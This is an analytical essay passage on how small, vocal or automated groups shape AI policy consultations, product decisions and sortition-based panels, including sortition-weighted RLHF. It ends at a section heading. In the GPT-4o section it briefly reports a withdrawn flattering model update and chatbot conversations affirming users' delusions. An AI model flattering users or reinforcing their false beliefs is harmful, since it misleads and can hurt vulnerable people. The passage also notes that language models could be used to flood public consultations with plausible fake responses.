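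In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, told the Commission that important questions remained about transparency, including public access to minutes and the committee's composition (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply of the European Commission (2026). But two days later her office announced that she had asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Outsiders still could not check whom the experts worked for.

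The AI Act's Advisory Forum, another EU body, has tried to balance its leadership. In November 2026 it elected co-chairs for two-year terms, one from a digital-rights organisation to represent non-commercial views and one from a Portuguese AI company to represent commercial views (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Sharing the chair should make it harder for either side to control the agenda, though non-commercial members will still have fewer staff to prepare for each meeting.

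## Small groups in consultations and product decisions

A small group can supply most of the responses to an open call and still fail to change the decision. Judging how much harm vocal minorities do in practice requires knowing who responded, whether the wider public disagreed with them, and what the decision-maker did. Few cases have good records of all three. Two British consultations and a protest by ChatGPT users come closest. By contrast, three calls for comment on AI policy drew hardly any responses.

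### Copyright and AI in Britain

Companies train AI models on enormous collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025, the British government consulted on what the law should require of these companies. It put forward four options and said which one it preferred.

| Option | Support among online respondents |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
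| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Let developers use works unless the rights holder opts out, with measures on transparency (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Let developers use works, with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

The percentages come from the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) and cover the 10,112 responses submitted through an online form. More than 1,400 people and organisations wrote by email instead. Not all named an option, but they generally expressed the same views.

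Most online responses would have supported licences even without the letter-writing campaign. Interested organisations had circulated template letters and template survey answers, and officials counted over 3,000 responses based on them. Of the 10,112 online responses, 88% is about 8,899. If exactly 3,000 responses used templates, and all of them were online and in favour of licences, removing them leaves 5,899 of 7,112 responses in favour, or 83%. The figure would be higher if some of the template responses came by email or opposed licences.

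The government also describes the templates as "just under a third" of all responses, which suggests a number nearer 3,800. Removing that many still leaves support at 81%. Support would fall to half only if about 7,700 of the online responses were templates.

The templates therefore did not determine the result, although the campaigns behind them may have had more influence than this calculation shows. Many respondents built on a template instead of copying it, and others may have heard about the consultation from a campaign and written their own responses. A novelist who sends her union's letter may also hold the view as firmly as one who drafts her own. Officials looking for arguments need to read that letter only once, but if they are counting people, they need to include everyone who sent it.

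Self-selection is a more likely explanation for such a lopsided result. The UK government says the figures partly reflect the large response from individual creators and the creative industries. Most respondents from the technology sector preferred one of the two options that let developers use works without a licence. Creators are a large group, and Olson thought large groups struggle to organise, but many creators already belonged to bodies that could alert them to the consultation. Two such bodies, the performers' union Equity and the Association of Photographers, also responded. People who might gain from cheaper or better AI tools had no comparable organisation. The government noted that the AI users who responded, such as researchers and museums, may not represent all the sectors that use AI.

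It is harder to establish whether the wider public disagreed with the creators. The December statement does not count responses by sector, and the answer depends heavily on that count. Suppose that 95% of creators wanted licences in all cases. If creators sent 80% of the online responses, then 60% of everyone else must have wanted the same to produce the overall figure of 88% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88). If creators sent 90% of the responses, the figure for everyone else falls to 25%.

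A representative poll could help, but only with the right question. Many people would probably say that AI companies should pay artists whose work they use. That answer would not show that they prefer compulsory licences to an opt-out, which also lets an artist refuse, or that they would still want licences if developers trained their models in another country instead. The consultation covered packages of measures that involved trade-offs, and few people outside the affected industries had reason to study them.

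### What the government did about copyright

The government promised that a human would read every response, without help from AI, and assigned about 80 officials to the job. They recorded the themes and overall sentiment of each response to see which policies people tended to favour together. Ministers also held roundtables and set up four working groups with more than 50 members from the creative industries, technology companies and universities.

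In March 2026 the UK government gave up its preferred option. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this to the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and in other countries' policies. But ministers did not adopt the option that 88% had chosen, or name a new preference. They said they would not reform the law until they were confident that reform would meet their aims for the economy and for citizens. The law therefore stays as it is for now, which was the option that 7% had chosen.

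*Opted out* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) criticises the delay because it leaves both creators and AI developers unsure of their legal position. It also asks what further evidence the government can gather that it did not already have in 11,500 responses.

Ministers also faced pressure from outside the consultation. While it was open, copyright became a major topic in Parliament's debates on a data bill, and the resulting Act required the government to publish the report and an economic assessment. Within the consultation, some respondents from AI and research also disliked the opt-out because they thought it would leave Britain with stricter rules than its competitors. With creators and part of the AI sector both opposed, the proposal would have struggled regardless of how many responses each side submitted.

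Respondents had a clearer success on a smaller question, though the government already leaned their way when it opened the consultation. British law gives copyright protection to works that a computer generates without a human author. Most people who answered the question wanted to end this protection, and the government now proposes to do so, though Osborne Clarke reads the report as a decision to wait before acting.

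Creators have a good claim to extra attention because developers use their work, creators know how licensing operates, and some of their associations have a mandate to speak for them. It would therefore be hasty to call their influence a distortion. Still, the 88% figure is not an estimate of public opinion, and the government was right not to treat it as one.

### Ninety thousand automated answers about vapes

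A British consultation on smoking and vaping in late 2023 had a much cruder problem, a false majority. It did not concern AI, but it is one of the best-documented cases. The government wanted to stop shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. It also asked how to discourage children from vaping, and one proposal was to restrict disposable vapes.

The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the consultation received 118,756 responses. Officials at the Department of Health and Social Care concluded that bots had sent 90,835 of them. Those responses did not follow the path a person would take through the form. Many were duplicates, and they arrived at high frequency from a small number of internet addresses. Officials discarded them and analysed the other 27,921.

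In October 2026, public-health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study in the journal *Tobacco Control* of the discarded responses, which they had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the 90,835 responses answered just three questions. More than 99.9% of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and the same share listed social media as the way the respondent had learned of the consultation. The bots left all 27 boxes for written comments blank.

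If officials had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Without the automated responses, 79.6% supported them and 18% opposed them. Supporters led by about 62 percentage points, or roughly 17,000 people, so about 17,000 automated responses would have produced a tie. Whoever was responsible sent more than five times that number, which made the operation easier to notice.

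Maani and Gilmore could not verify the officials' classification. The department refused their first request because of the cost, then cited legal exemptions to withhold technical and demographic data. It has not disclosed its exact detection methods. The contents it did release strongly suggest automation, since tens of thousands of people acting separately would be unlikely to have skipped the same questions and agreed so completely. But a campaign website that filled in the form on behalf of real supporters might produce some of the same patterns, and outsiders would need the withheld data to rule that out.

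The evidence does not support calling the senders "AI bots", as some coverage has. Bot Mutiny traces the phrase to the *Guardian*. The officials wrote of automated programs, and the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), a press release from Gilmore's university, also refers only to bots and automation. The study does not identify the technology. A simple script can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times without a language model.

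The sender is also unknown. Maani and Gilmore consider the pattern consistent with earlier efforts by the tobacco industry, and point to a consultation on plain cigarette packaging in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. The vaping consultation required people to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 respondents did. Of those who answered the question about disposable vapes, 64% wanted restrictions, which is slightly at odds with the suspicion of tobacco industry involvement. But someone running a covert campaign would not have declared an interest, and the form did not ask about links to vaping companies, which had a more direct stake in the answer.

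Language models could make the next attempt much harder to detect. They can fill 27 comment boxes with varied, plausible text, and an operator can spread the responses over several weeks and thousands of internet addresses. Maani and Gilmore recommend better screening and direct questions about conflicts of interest, but they doubt that technical barriers will remove the incentive to cheat. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, quoted in Bot Mutiny, adds that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

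People can also see bots where there are none. An opinion article in The Critic describes a dispute over an EU consultation that affected the price of vaping products. A newsletter carried claims of automated responses and one commentator's suggestion that the European Commission disregard the results. Within hours, journalists at a harm reduction website published an analysis they had worked on for weeks. They had found little repeated text and no suspicious bursts of submissions. The website and the article both seem sympathetic to vapers, and varied wording is weaker evidence of human authorship than it used to be. But the EU responses were public, so anyone who doubted the analysis could repeat it. Nobody can check the British department's conclusion in the same way because it withheld its data, though the conclusion was probably correct.

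### How the genuine answers compared with polls

The 27,921 people and organisations left after the bots were removed were still volunteers. The polling company YouGov had asked the public about two of the same proposals, so we can roughly check how far the volunteers differed from everyone else. The results appear in *Two thirds of the public back raising the age of sale* (2023), by the anti-smoking charity ASH, and in an undated statement by the Scottish Greens.

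| Proposal | Consultation, without bots | YouGov poll |
|---|---|---|
| Never sell tobacco to people born from 2009 on | 63% for, 32% against | 67% for, 14% against (England) |
| Ban disposable vapes | 69% for, 26% against | About 75% for (whole UK) |

Both organisations campaigned for the policy in question, so they had reason to publicise a favourable poll. Even so, support was similar in the consultation and in the polls, though opposition to the tobacco rule was more than twice as high in the consultation. About a fifth of people in the poll neither backed nor opposed the rule, while only 5% of the consultation's respondents said they didn't know. People without an opinion rarely fill in a government form, and their absence here seems to have inflated opposition much more than support.

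Children were also underrepresented, although the consultation was largely about their vaping. People under 18 made up about 0.9% of the individuals who responded, but the two teenage groups that officials counted, from 13 to 17, make up 5.8% of the population. Their weight ratio was therefore about 0.16, compared with about 1.8 for adults aged 35 to 54. Many of those adults were presumably parents, who have a legitimate interest but may not know why a 15-year-old picks one vape over another.

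Officials did not always follow the majority. Among valid respondents, 51% opposed restricting vape flavours and 47% supported it, but the UK government described the feedback as showing support for regulating flavours, packaging and displays. That was wrong about flavours. The government announced that it would seek powers over all three, and it had other evidence that may well have justified this decision, including research suggesting that fruit and sweet flavours attract children. It also went ahead with the ban on disposable vapes, which respondents did support.

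### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and stopped letting people choose older models in ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, whose flattering update it had withdrawn that April. Within days, it gave in to a group of users who objected.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately. Some people had lost a tool their work depended on, and others felt they had lost a companion. A post crediting GPT-4o with helping its writer through anxiety and depression received 10,000 upvotes. On Sunday Sam Altman said that GPT-4o would return. He also wrote that it had been a mistake to remove, without warning, models that people relied on.

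ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so the post had one upvote for every 70,000 of them. Even if each upvote represented 1,000 people who felt the same and did not click, that group would have been only 1.4% of users. OpenAI could not learn the true share from Reddit, because most ChatGPT users never visit the forum and some people who upvote a complaint do not feel the loss themselves. Past usage was also of little help, because GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's standard model and people who had used it every day might have been just as happy with its replacement.

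OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure measures daily use, so it doesn't show what share of users had protested the previous August.

For one thing, it dates from more than five months later. In the meantime OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and said that it had improved their personality in response to the protesters' feedback. Someone who was angry in August might have switched happily by December, and anyone who had left ChatGPT in protest was no longer counted.

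The figure also depends on who could choose GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored it for paying subscribers, and most ChatGPT users don't pay. If the 0.1% is a share of all users and one user in 20 subscribes, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so on a given day. A subscriber who used it only on Saturdays would be missing from the count on other days. Even 0.1% of 700 million users would be 700,000 people.

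The 0.1% figure was more relevant to OpenAI's decision in January about whether enough people still used the model to justify keeping it. OpenAI could answer that question only because it had restored the model first. When a company can easily reverse a decision, giving in to a vocal group for a few months and observing what people do may be a better test than polling them during the dispute.

Giving way to the protesters also took little from other users. Those who preferred GPT-5 did not have to use GPT-4o, so the majority lost little beyond the computing power needed to run a second model. A copyright law, by contrast, binds everyone. Protesters' small share of the user base therefore matters much less when they ask for an option than when they ask for a rule.

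However, OpenAI said that the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which far more people used. It added settings that let users choose how warm and enthusiastic the models are, but most people don't change settings. If the protest also changed the models' default manner, a small group influenced how ChatGPT talks to hundreds of millions of people who had not complained.

The attachment may also have harmed some users. Platformer cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, dozens of which contained delusional claims that the user appeared to believe. The conversations were not a random sample and did not all involve GPT-4o, so they don't show how common the problem was among the protesters. But someone who depends emotionally on a chatbot is poorly placed to judge whether the dependence is good for them. Although the protesters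 could best describe what they had lost, OpenAI needed other evidence, for instance from clinicians, on whether restoring GPT-4o was safe.

Much of the anger was about the lack of warning, and OpenAI could have given warning without knowing its users' preferences. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing three Claude 3 models, and shut them off two months later. About 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco, but Anthropic did not restore the models. Platformer recommended that companies give several months' notice. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement.

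### Calls that hardly anyone answered

Governments that ask the public about AI policy hear from too few people more often than from too many. The table compares the British consultations with the three that Aaronson and Moreno studied. Population figures are approximate.

| Consultation | Responses | Residents per response |
|---|---|---|
| UK, smoking and vaping, without bots | 27,921 | 2,400 |
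| UK, copyright and AI | 11,520 | 6,000 |
| Australia, responsible AI | 510 | 52,000 |
| Colombia, AI roadmap | 73 | 710,000 |
| United States, openly available models | 326 | 1,000,000 |

With numbers this low, a single university class of 30 filling in the Colombian form together would have supplied 29% of all responses.

Colombia's science ministry opened the consultation on its draft roadmap on 29 January 2024 and closed it on 6 February. It did not attach the draft to the call for comments, which it posted on social media only five days before the deadline. On 12 February, six days after the deadline, it published a final version with the same structure and content as the draft and no indication of what had changed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant contributions. That may be true, since six days is enough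 time to read 73 forms, but respondents could not check it.

The American consultation lasted about five weeks and was more demanding. It had nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. On 21 March 2024, six days before comments closed, the official in charge said in a speech that his agency had "listened to concerns". The agency's report that July mentioned the consultation but did not show how any comment had affected its conclusions.

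Australia did better on both counts. Its consultation lasted two months and included a series of meetings. It also overlapped with the final report of an inquiry into Robodebt, a scheme in which the government unlawfully used an automated system to demand welfare repayments. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made Australians more willing to take part, so the higher turnout may have been partly due to luck. In January 2024 the government published a response that linked concerns to planned actions and replied to particular submissions, including those from the software company Salesforce and an anonymous individual.

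Aaronson and Moreno nonetheless conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, because none really changed its policy in response to the comments. This seems harsh on Australia, which set up a temporary expert group partly because submissions had asked for specialist oversight. The published record supports their conclusion about the other two, although officials can be persuaded by a comment without mentioning it.

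Officials who receive 73 responses have good reason not to treat them as the opinion of 52 million people. They can ignore the percentages and still use the comments. For example, one Colombian respondent complained that the draft was hard to find, which the ministry could have confirmed by checking its website.

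## Choosing participants by lot and reweighting volunteers

Officials who receive lopsided comments can only guess what everyone else thinks, but they have less to guess if they control who takes part. Citizens' panels do this by choosing people by lottery, a method called sortition. In February 2026, researchers applied it to the raters who train a chatbot.

### Random invitations and quotas

In a pure lottery, organisers would draw names from the whole population and everyone would have the same chance of a seat. This fails because most people decline. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports a typical acceptance rate of 2% to 5%, and people with degrees are among those more likely to accept. Organisers therefore invite thousands of people at random and draw the panel by lottery from the pool of those who accept, subject to quotas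 such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

Quotas give volunteers from a group that is scarce in the pool a better chance of a seat. Suppose half of a city's adults have degrees, and the city invites 2,000 graduates and 2,000 non-graduates. If 4% of the graduates and 1% of the non-graduates accept, the pool contains 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates. The panel has ten seats for each group, so a graduate in the pool has a 12.5% chance of a seat and a non-graduate has a 50% chance.

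Selecting a smaller share of the graduates who accept cancels out their higher acceptance rate. Of the graduates invited, 4% accept and 12.5% of those are selected, so each has a 0.5% chance of reaching the panel. Invited non-graduates have the same 0.5% chance, because 1% accept and 50% of those are selected.

In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) extend this reasoning to many traits at once. They estimate the probability q that someone with a volunteer's traits accepts an invitation, then select that volunteer with a probability proportional to 1/q. In the example, 1/q is 25 for graduates and 100 for non-graduates, which gives the same four-to-one ratio. They tested the method on data from Climate Assembly UK, a 110-person panel held in 2020. Highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people had been more likely to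 volunteer. In simulations, the method gave everyone close to the same overall chance of a seat, while the selection software then in use gave some people less than half the chance they would have had if everyone's chances were equal.

Random invitations also limit the influence of organised campaigns. Suppose a campaign has 5,000 members in a city of a million adults. If all of them and 1,000 other people respond to an open call, the campaign sends 83% of the comments. If the city instead invites 20,000 adults at random, only about 100 of them will be members. Even if all 100 accept and only 3% of the others do, members make up 14% of the pool. That is far from a majority, but still about 29 times their share of the city's adults, and quotas on age or education may do nothing to reduce this overrepresentation.

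### The LEXIMIN rule

When quotas cover several traits, many panels can satisfy them, so organisers need a rule for choosing one. Suppose 14 people volunteer for a panel of four on AI. The quotas require two graduates and two non-graduates, and also two people who use AI and two who don't. The table shows each volunteer's chance of a seat under three rules.

| Volunteers | Number in pool | Always two graduates who use AI and two non-graduates who don't | LEXIMIN | Every valid panel equally likely |
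|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates who use AI | 8 | 25% | 20% | 16% |
| Graduates who don't | 2 | 0% | 20% | 35% |
| Non-graduates who use AI | 2 | 0% | 20% | 35% |
| Non-graduates who don't | 2 | 100% | 80% | 65% |

The rule in the third column meets every quota but gives four volunteers no chance of selection. LEXIMIN, which Flanigan, Gölz and their co-authors introduced, prevents this where possible by making the lowest individual chance as high as the quotas allow, then doing the same for the second-lowest, and so on. Here the highest chance any rule can guarantee everyone is 20%.

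Real pools have too many possible panels to list, so the software starts with a few valid panels, finds the fairest lottery over them, and adds the panel that would most improve fairness. It repeats the last two steps until no other panel would help.

In one real case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%. With the older software, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.03% chance, and LEXIMIN raised that minimum to 2.6%. LEXIMIN was substantially fairer than the older software in nine of the ten cases that Flanigan and colleagues examined. Organisers can also make the draw public. For a panel in Michigan, they prepared 1,000 numbered panels and chose one by drawing three digits from lottery machines. Each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

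LEXIMIN rewards people who lie about their traits. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) attributes this to the rule itself, which raises low chances of selection without limiting high ones. In the example, a graduate who uses AI could raise her chance from 20% to about 52% by claiming to have no degree and never to use AI. Organisers could ask for proof of a degree, but hardly anyone can prove that they don't use a chatbot.

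LEXIMIN also sets each person's chance of selection but not who serves with whom. A lottery could produce the LEXIMIN column by drawing the four volunteers in the middle two rows as a panel one time in five, so that those four serve together or not at all. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead makes every valid panel equally likely, as in the last column. Drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas gives the same result, but the paper's software is much faster and could handle 78 of 86 real selection problems.

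De Azevedo and Gölz's method gives a lower minimum chance of selection, 16% instead of 20% in the example, but its panels tend to contain more varied combinations of traits. When they left out one set of quotas, such as age, their panels were more likely than LEXIMIN-type panels to meet those quotas by chance. The method may therefore suit organisers who worry about groups for which nobody thought to set a quota.

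### Training a model on a drawn panel

Raters are also volunteers of a kind, and a developer can draw a panel from them. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) did this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their pool was 1,394 people from PRISM, an international dataset of people's conversations with AI models. They set quotas to match US adults on seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. For most categories, the share of the panel could differ from the share of the US population by up to a tenth of the population share. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 raters.

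The researchers trained models in two ways. The Hard Panel method draws one panel of 145 raters by LEXIMIN and uses only their comparisons. The Soft Panel method keeps the whole pool but weights each rater by their probability of selection.

Both methods first average over each rater's own comparisons. Let Lᵢ be the average loss for rater i, where the loss measures how poorly the model fits that rater's choices. The Hard Panel method trains the model to reduce the mean of Lᵢ over the 145 panel members. The Soft Panel method trains it to reduce

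(π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ) / 145,

where πᵢ is rater i's probability of selection and n is the number of raters in the pool. These probabilities add up to 145, so the Soft Panel formula equals the average of the Hard Panel formula over all the panels that the lottery might draw.

Because of the averaging, someone who made 200 comparisons has no more influence than an equally weighted rater who made 20. In the earlier example, five full-time raters supply 68% of a company's comparisons but make up 5% of its raters, and averaging cuts their influence to 5%. The drawback is that someone who made a single careless comparison has as much influence as someone who made 200 careful ones, so a developer might reasonably require a minimum number of comparisons.

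### How the trained models compared

Sana and colleagues trained versions of Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They evaluated the versions against the 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the versions' answers to each question five times, in shuffled order.

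| Rank | Version | Raters | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 |
| 2 | PRISM's own subset chosen to represent the US | 230 | 9,541 |
| 3 | Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| 4 | Everyone, with every comparison counting equally | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| 5 | No training on preferences | 0 | 0 |

The versions ranked in the same order at all three model sizes, and the Soft Panel's lead over the version trained on everyone grew with size. In the largest models, the Hard Panel version won 62% of direct comparisons with the version trained on everyone, while the Soft Panel version won only 52%.

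Better representation may not be the main reason for this ranking. The two panel methods have the same target on average, yet the Hard Panel did much better. Both versions trained on small datasets also did better than both trained on the whole pool. All trained versions received the same number of updates, so the Hard Panel model was trained on each comparison about 20 times and the full-pool models on each one twice. When Sana and colleagues retrained the small-data versions for fewer steps, the order held but the gaps shrank. They also drew only one panel, and it may have been a lucky draw. Training a model on data from 145 raters picked without quotas would show how much the quotas contributed.

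Limiting the influence of prolific raters could explain some or all of the Soft Panel's small, two-point lead over the version trained on everyone. The Soft Panel's training equalised the influence of prolific and occasional raters and also matched raters to the US population, while the other version's training did neither.

Another problem is that the yardstick came from the American public. A model that scores well on it follows principles that Americans endorsed. That is a good result for a chatbot meant to serve Americans, but it is little evidence that the model's answers are ethically better or would suit anyone else. Those principles also had broad support in both opinion groups, and the choice of panel members matters least when nearly everyone agrees. A harder test would use questions that divide Americans and have people judge the answers.

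Demographic traits are also imperfect proxies for values. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and 27 were in Britain. A British nurse and an American nurse of the same age, religion and education fill the same quotas, but they may disagree about guns or free speech. The researchers accepted raters from other countries because PRISM had too few Americans to fill the quotas. Few other public datasets record raters' traits, so a developer using the method will probably have to collect sensitive personal data first.

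### Citizens' panels on AI

Citizens' panels choose members by lot and then have them discuss the issue. The first national panel on AI in the United States met online in October 2023, according to Brookings. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes the panel, which brought together 40 randomly selected adults from 21 states for eight days. They heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists about systems that use search histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data. George Washington University notes that participants were paid, which helps people who could not otherwise give up the time.

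Most participants wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. They also agreed that a system that violates people's rights does serious harm even if it is "technically correct". Nearly all said afterwards that they knew enough to tell someone what AI is and does, which is encouraging, but confidence is a weak measure of learning. Zhang, who led the project, recommended that federal agencies use such assemblies when they make AI policy, but she didn't name any decision that this one changed.

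A citizens' jury in Brussels had the narrower task of considering a hypothetical AI system that would decide which households get electricity during a shortage. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) are unusually frank about the jury's problems in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*. The organisers recruited 100 volunteers through online and street campaigns, then drew 20 by a lottery designed to match the city's population. Because the first stage was effectively an open call, the lottery could only choose among people who had already volunteered.

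The jury produced seven principles, such as meeting everyone's primary needs and limiting data collection. Pop Stefanija and Heyman had hoped a jury would improve on the abstract lists that experts write, but they admit that the jury's list resembles those. This was partly because the system did not exist yet, so nobody could answer the jurors' repeated questions about how it would work and what data it would use. The discussion was richer than the list. In one exercise, jurors had to decide which of two fictional households should keep its power, and some of what they said implied that such choices might be too complex for an AI system to make.

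Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has worked more closely with companies. In November 2025 it held a forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act for a user. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from nationally representative samples in the United States and India took part. They favoured using agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, but less so if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing.

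Someone who is more open to an agent if it has safeguards may have held that view before the forum. To find out what deliberation changed, organisers need answers from participants before and after, and from similar people who did not take part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports using such control groups in October 2025, when the lab asked people about proposals in Colorado's AI law. There were 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Groups of that size can reveal only large effects. If about half of each group supports a proposal, the national groups would have to differ by roughly 9 percentage points, and the Colorado groups by 18, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

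### From recommendations to decisions

Two citizens' assemblies commissioned by the Irish parliament led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. The panels on AI have had no comparable effect so far. After the November forum, Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls public consultation an important step towards understanding what people expect. Neither company names a product that it changed. Like Meta's earlier forums, this one was purely advisory.

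Several proposals would connect panels to decisions. A report featured by the Social Science Research Council proposes that the leaders of AI governance create "docking points", places in their procedures where they must consider evidence from public deliberation. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose a more ambitious role for their global assembly. They argue that AI companies and governments would rather slow down together than race, but that each fears the others will not keep to a slower pace. Inspectors whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own safety thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang hope that all sides would trust an assembly independent of both companies and states to act as a witness. It is doubtful that the American and Chinese governments would trust it, since each would probably want a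 say in how its members were recruited and briefed.

### People who decline

A lottery can correct for differences that organisers measure, but people who accept an invitation may still differ from otherwise similar people who decline. Suppose half of a city's non-graduates worry about AI. If 0.5% of the worried accept an invitation and 1.5% of the others do, three-quarters of the non-graduates in the pool will be unworried. The panel can then have the right number of non-graduates and still misrepresent what non-graduates think. The direction of the bias is hard to predict, because on another topic the worried might be more willing to attend.

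Organisers can also ask volunteers about their attitudes and set quotas for those. Climate Assembly UK asked its volunteers how concerned they were about climate change. People "not at all concerned" were entitled to 6.5 of the 110 seats, but only four of them were among the roughly 1,700 volunteers. If they received their proportional share of the 60,000 or so invitations, about one in 900 accepted, compared with one in 35 overall. Even if all four joined the panel, their group would have less than two-thirds of its share of seats, and the four would have to represent some 3,500 invited people who shared their view. Flanigan and colleagues conclude that the organisers should have sent many more invitations. That would bring in more unconcerned people, but they could still be unrepresentative if those who accept differ from those who don't.

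Weighting has the same limit. It works only if everyone has some chance of accepting. If a certain kind of person never accepts, no weight can make up for their absence. Higher pay, childcare and shorter sessions might persuade some of those people to attend.

Panels also lose members after they begin. Of the 20 jurors selected in Brussels, 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the third, although the organisers paid them and held the eight-hour sessions at weekends. The nine who finished were presumably among the keenest of 100 people already keen enough to volunteer, so the quotas at the start don't guarantee that the final group resembled the city.

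### Confident speakers and the organisers' briefing

Confident speakers can become a vocal minority even within a representative panel, because members with equal seats do not have equal influence over the discussion. If two people at a table of eight do half the talking, their weight ratio in speaking time is 2, while the other six have a ratio of about 0.67. Facilitators can limit this by timing speakers and inviting quiet members to talk, and a secret ballot lets people disagree with whoever dominated. Individual questionnaires before and after the discussion would show whether opinions at each table had moved towards those of its most talkative members.

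A panel's organisers have more influence than any speaker because they choose the question. In Brussels, the researchers told facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether the city should use AI at all, since their project was about how to design such a system. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". Meta lists the guiding questions of the November forum as how AI agents should be used and where users see most value in them. In both questions, Meta assumes that companies will release agents, which is reasonable for a product team but leaves out the option of not releasing them, which some citizens might prefer.

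The choice of experts matters too. The Brussels jury heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar. Pop Stefanija and Heyman could have invited members of local energy-sharing groups but did not, partly for practical reasons and partly because of their assumptions about who counts as an expert. Stanford had academics and civil-society groups check the forum's briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of those reviewers also answered participants' questions. This is a useful safeguard, especially when the partners include companies with a stake in the answers. It would be stronger if critics of the product could add a page to the briefing and panel members could call witnesses whom the organisers had not chosen.

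### Groups too small for a seat

A perfectly proportional panel can still leave out a small group. In the earlier helpline example, people with speech impairments made up 1% of residents. The table shows how often a purely random panel would include none of them.

| Panel size | Expected members from a 1% group | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 40 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 110 | 1.1 | 33% |
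| 500 | 5 | 0.7% |

A panel of 40, the size of the 2023 American assembly, would miss the group two times out of three. When it did include a member of the group, that person would usually be the only one and would have to explain the problem to 39 people who had never had it. The fairness guarantee in Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues' method likewise applies only when each quota category is large enough for about one seat. In a world assembly of 1,000, each seat would represent about eight million people, so many small countries would usually have none.

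Adding quotas does not solve this, because traits combine. Seven traits with four categories each produce 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, far more than any panel has seats. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) notes that the number of quotas can grow exponentially and that the quotas can become impossible to satisfy together. Organisers therefore set quotas for one trait at a time, and a panel with the right number of women and the right number of young people may have hardly any young women. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) describes an EU-funded project to help assemblies take account of such overlaps. Organisers can set quotas for a few important combinations, but somebody has to decide which ones to include.

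The smallest groups can also be left out because of how organisers define categories. Sana and colleagues set no quotas for raters who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say", because too few raters gave these answers and their meaning was too ambiguous. People whose religion was not listed therefore had no guaranteed representation on that trait.

Organisers who know which small group a system affects can reserve seats for its members, but the panel then no longer mirrors the population. They could instead hold a separate session with the group first and put its evidence in the main panel's briefing. For the helpline, ten residents with speech impairments could record their failed calls for the panel to hear. The panel would stay proportional, and its members would know about the fault before they voted.

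## Vote-counting rules that limit or protect small groups

An organiser who has to accept whoever turns up can still decide how to count their answers. A plain count favours the side that brings more people. Group-aware consensus, bridging and quadratic voting can each give a small group more weight than a plain count would, but they help different groups, and campaigns can exploit them in different ways.

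### Group-aware consensus

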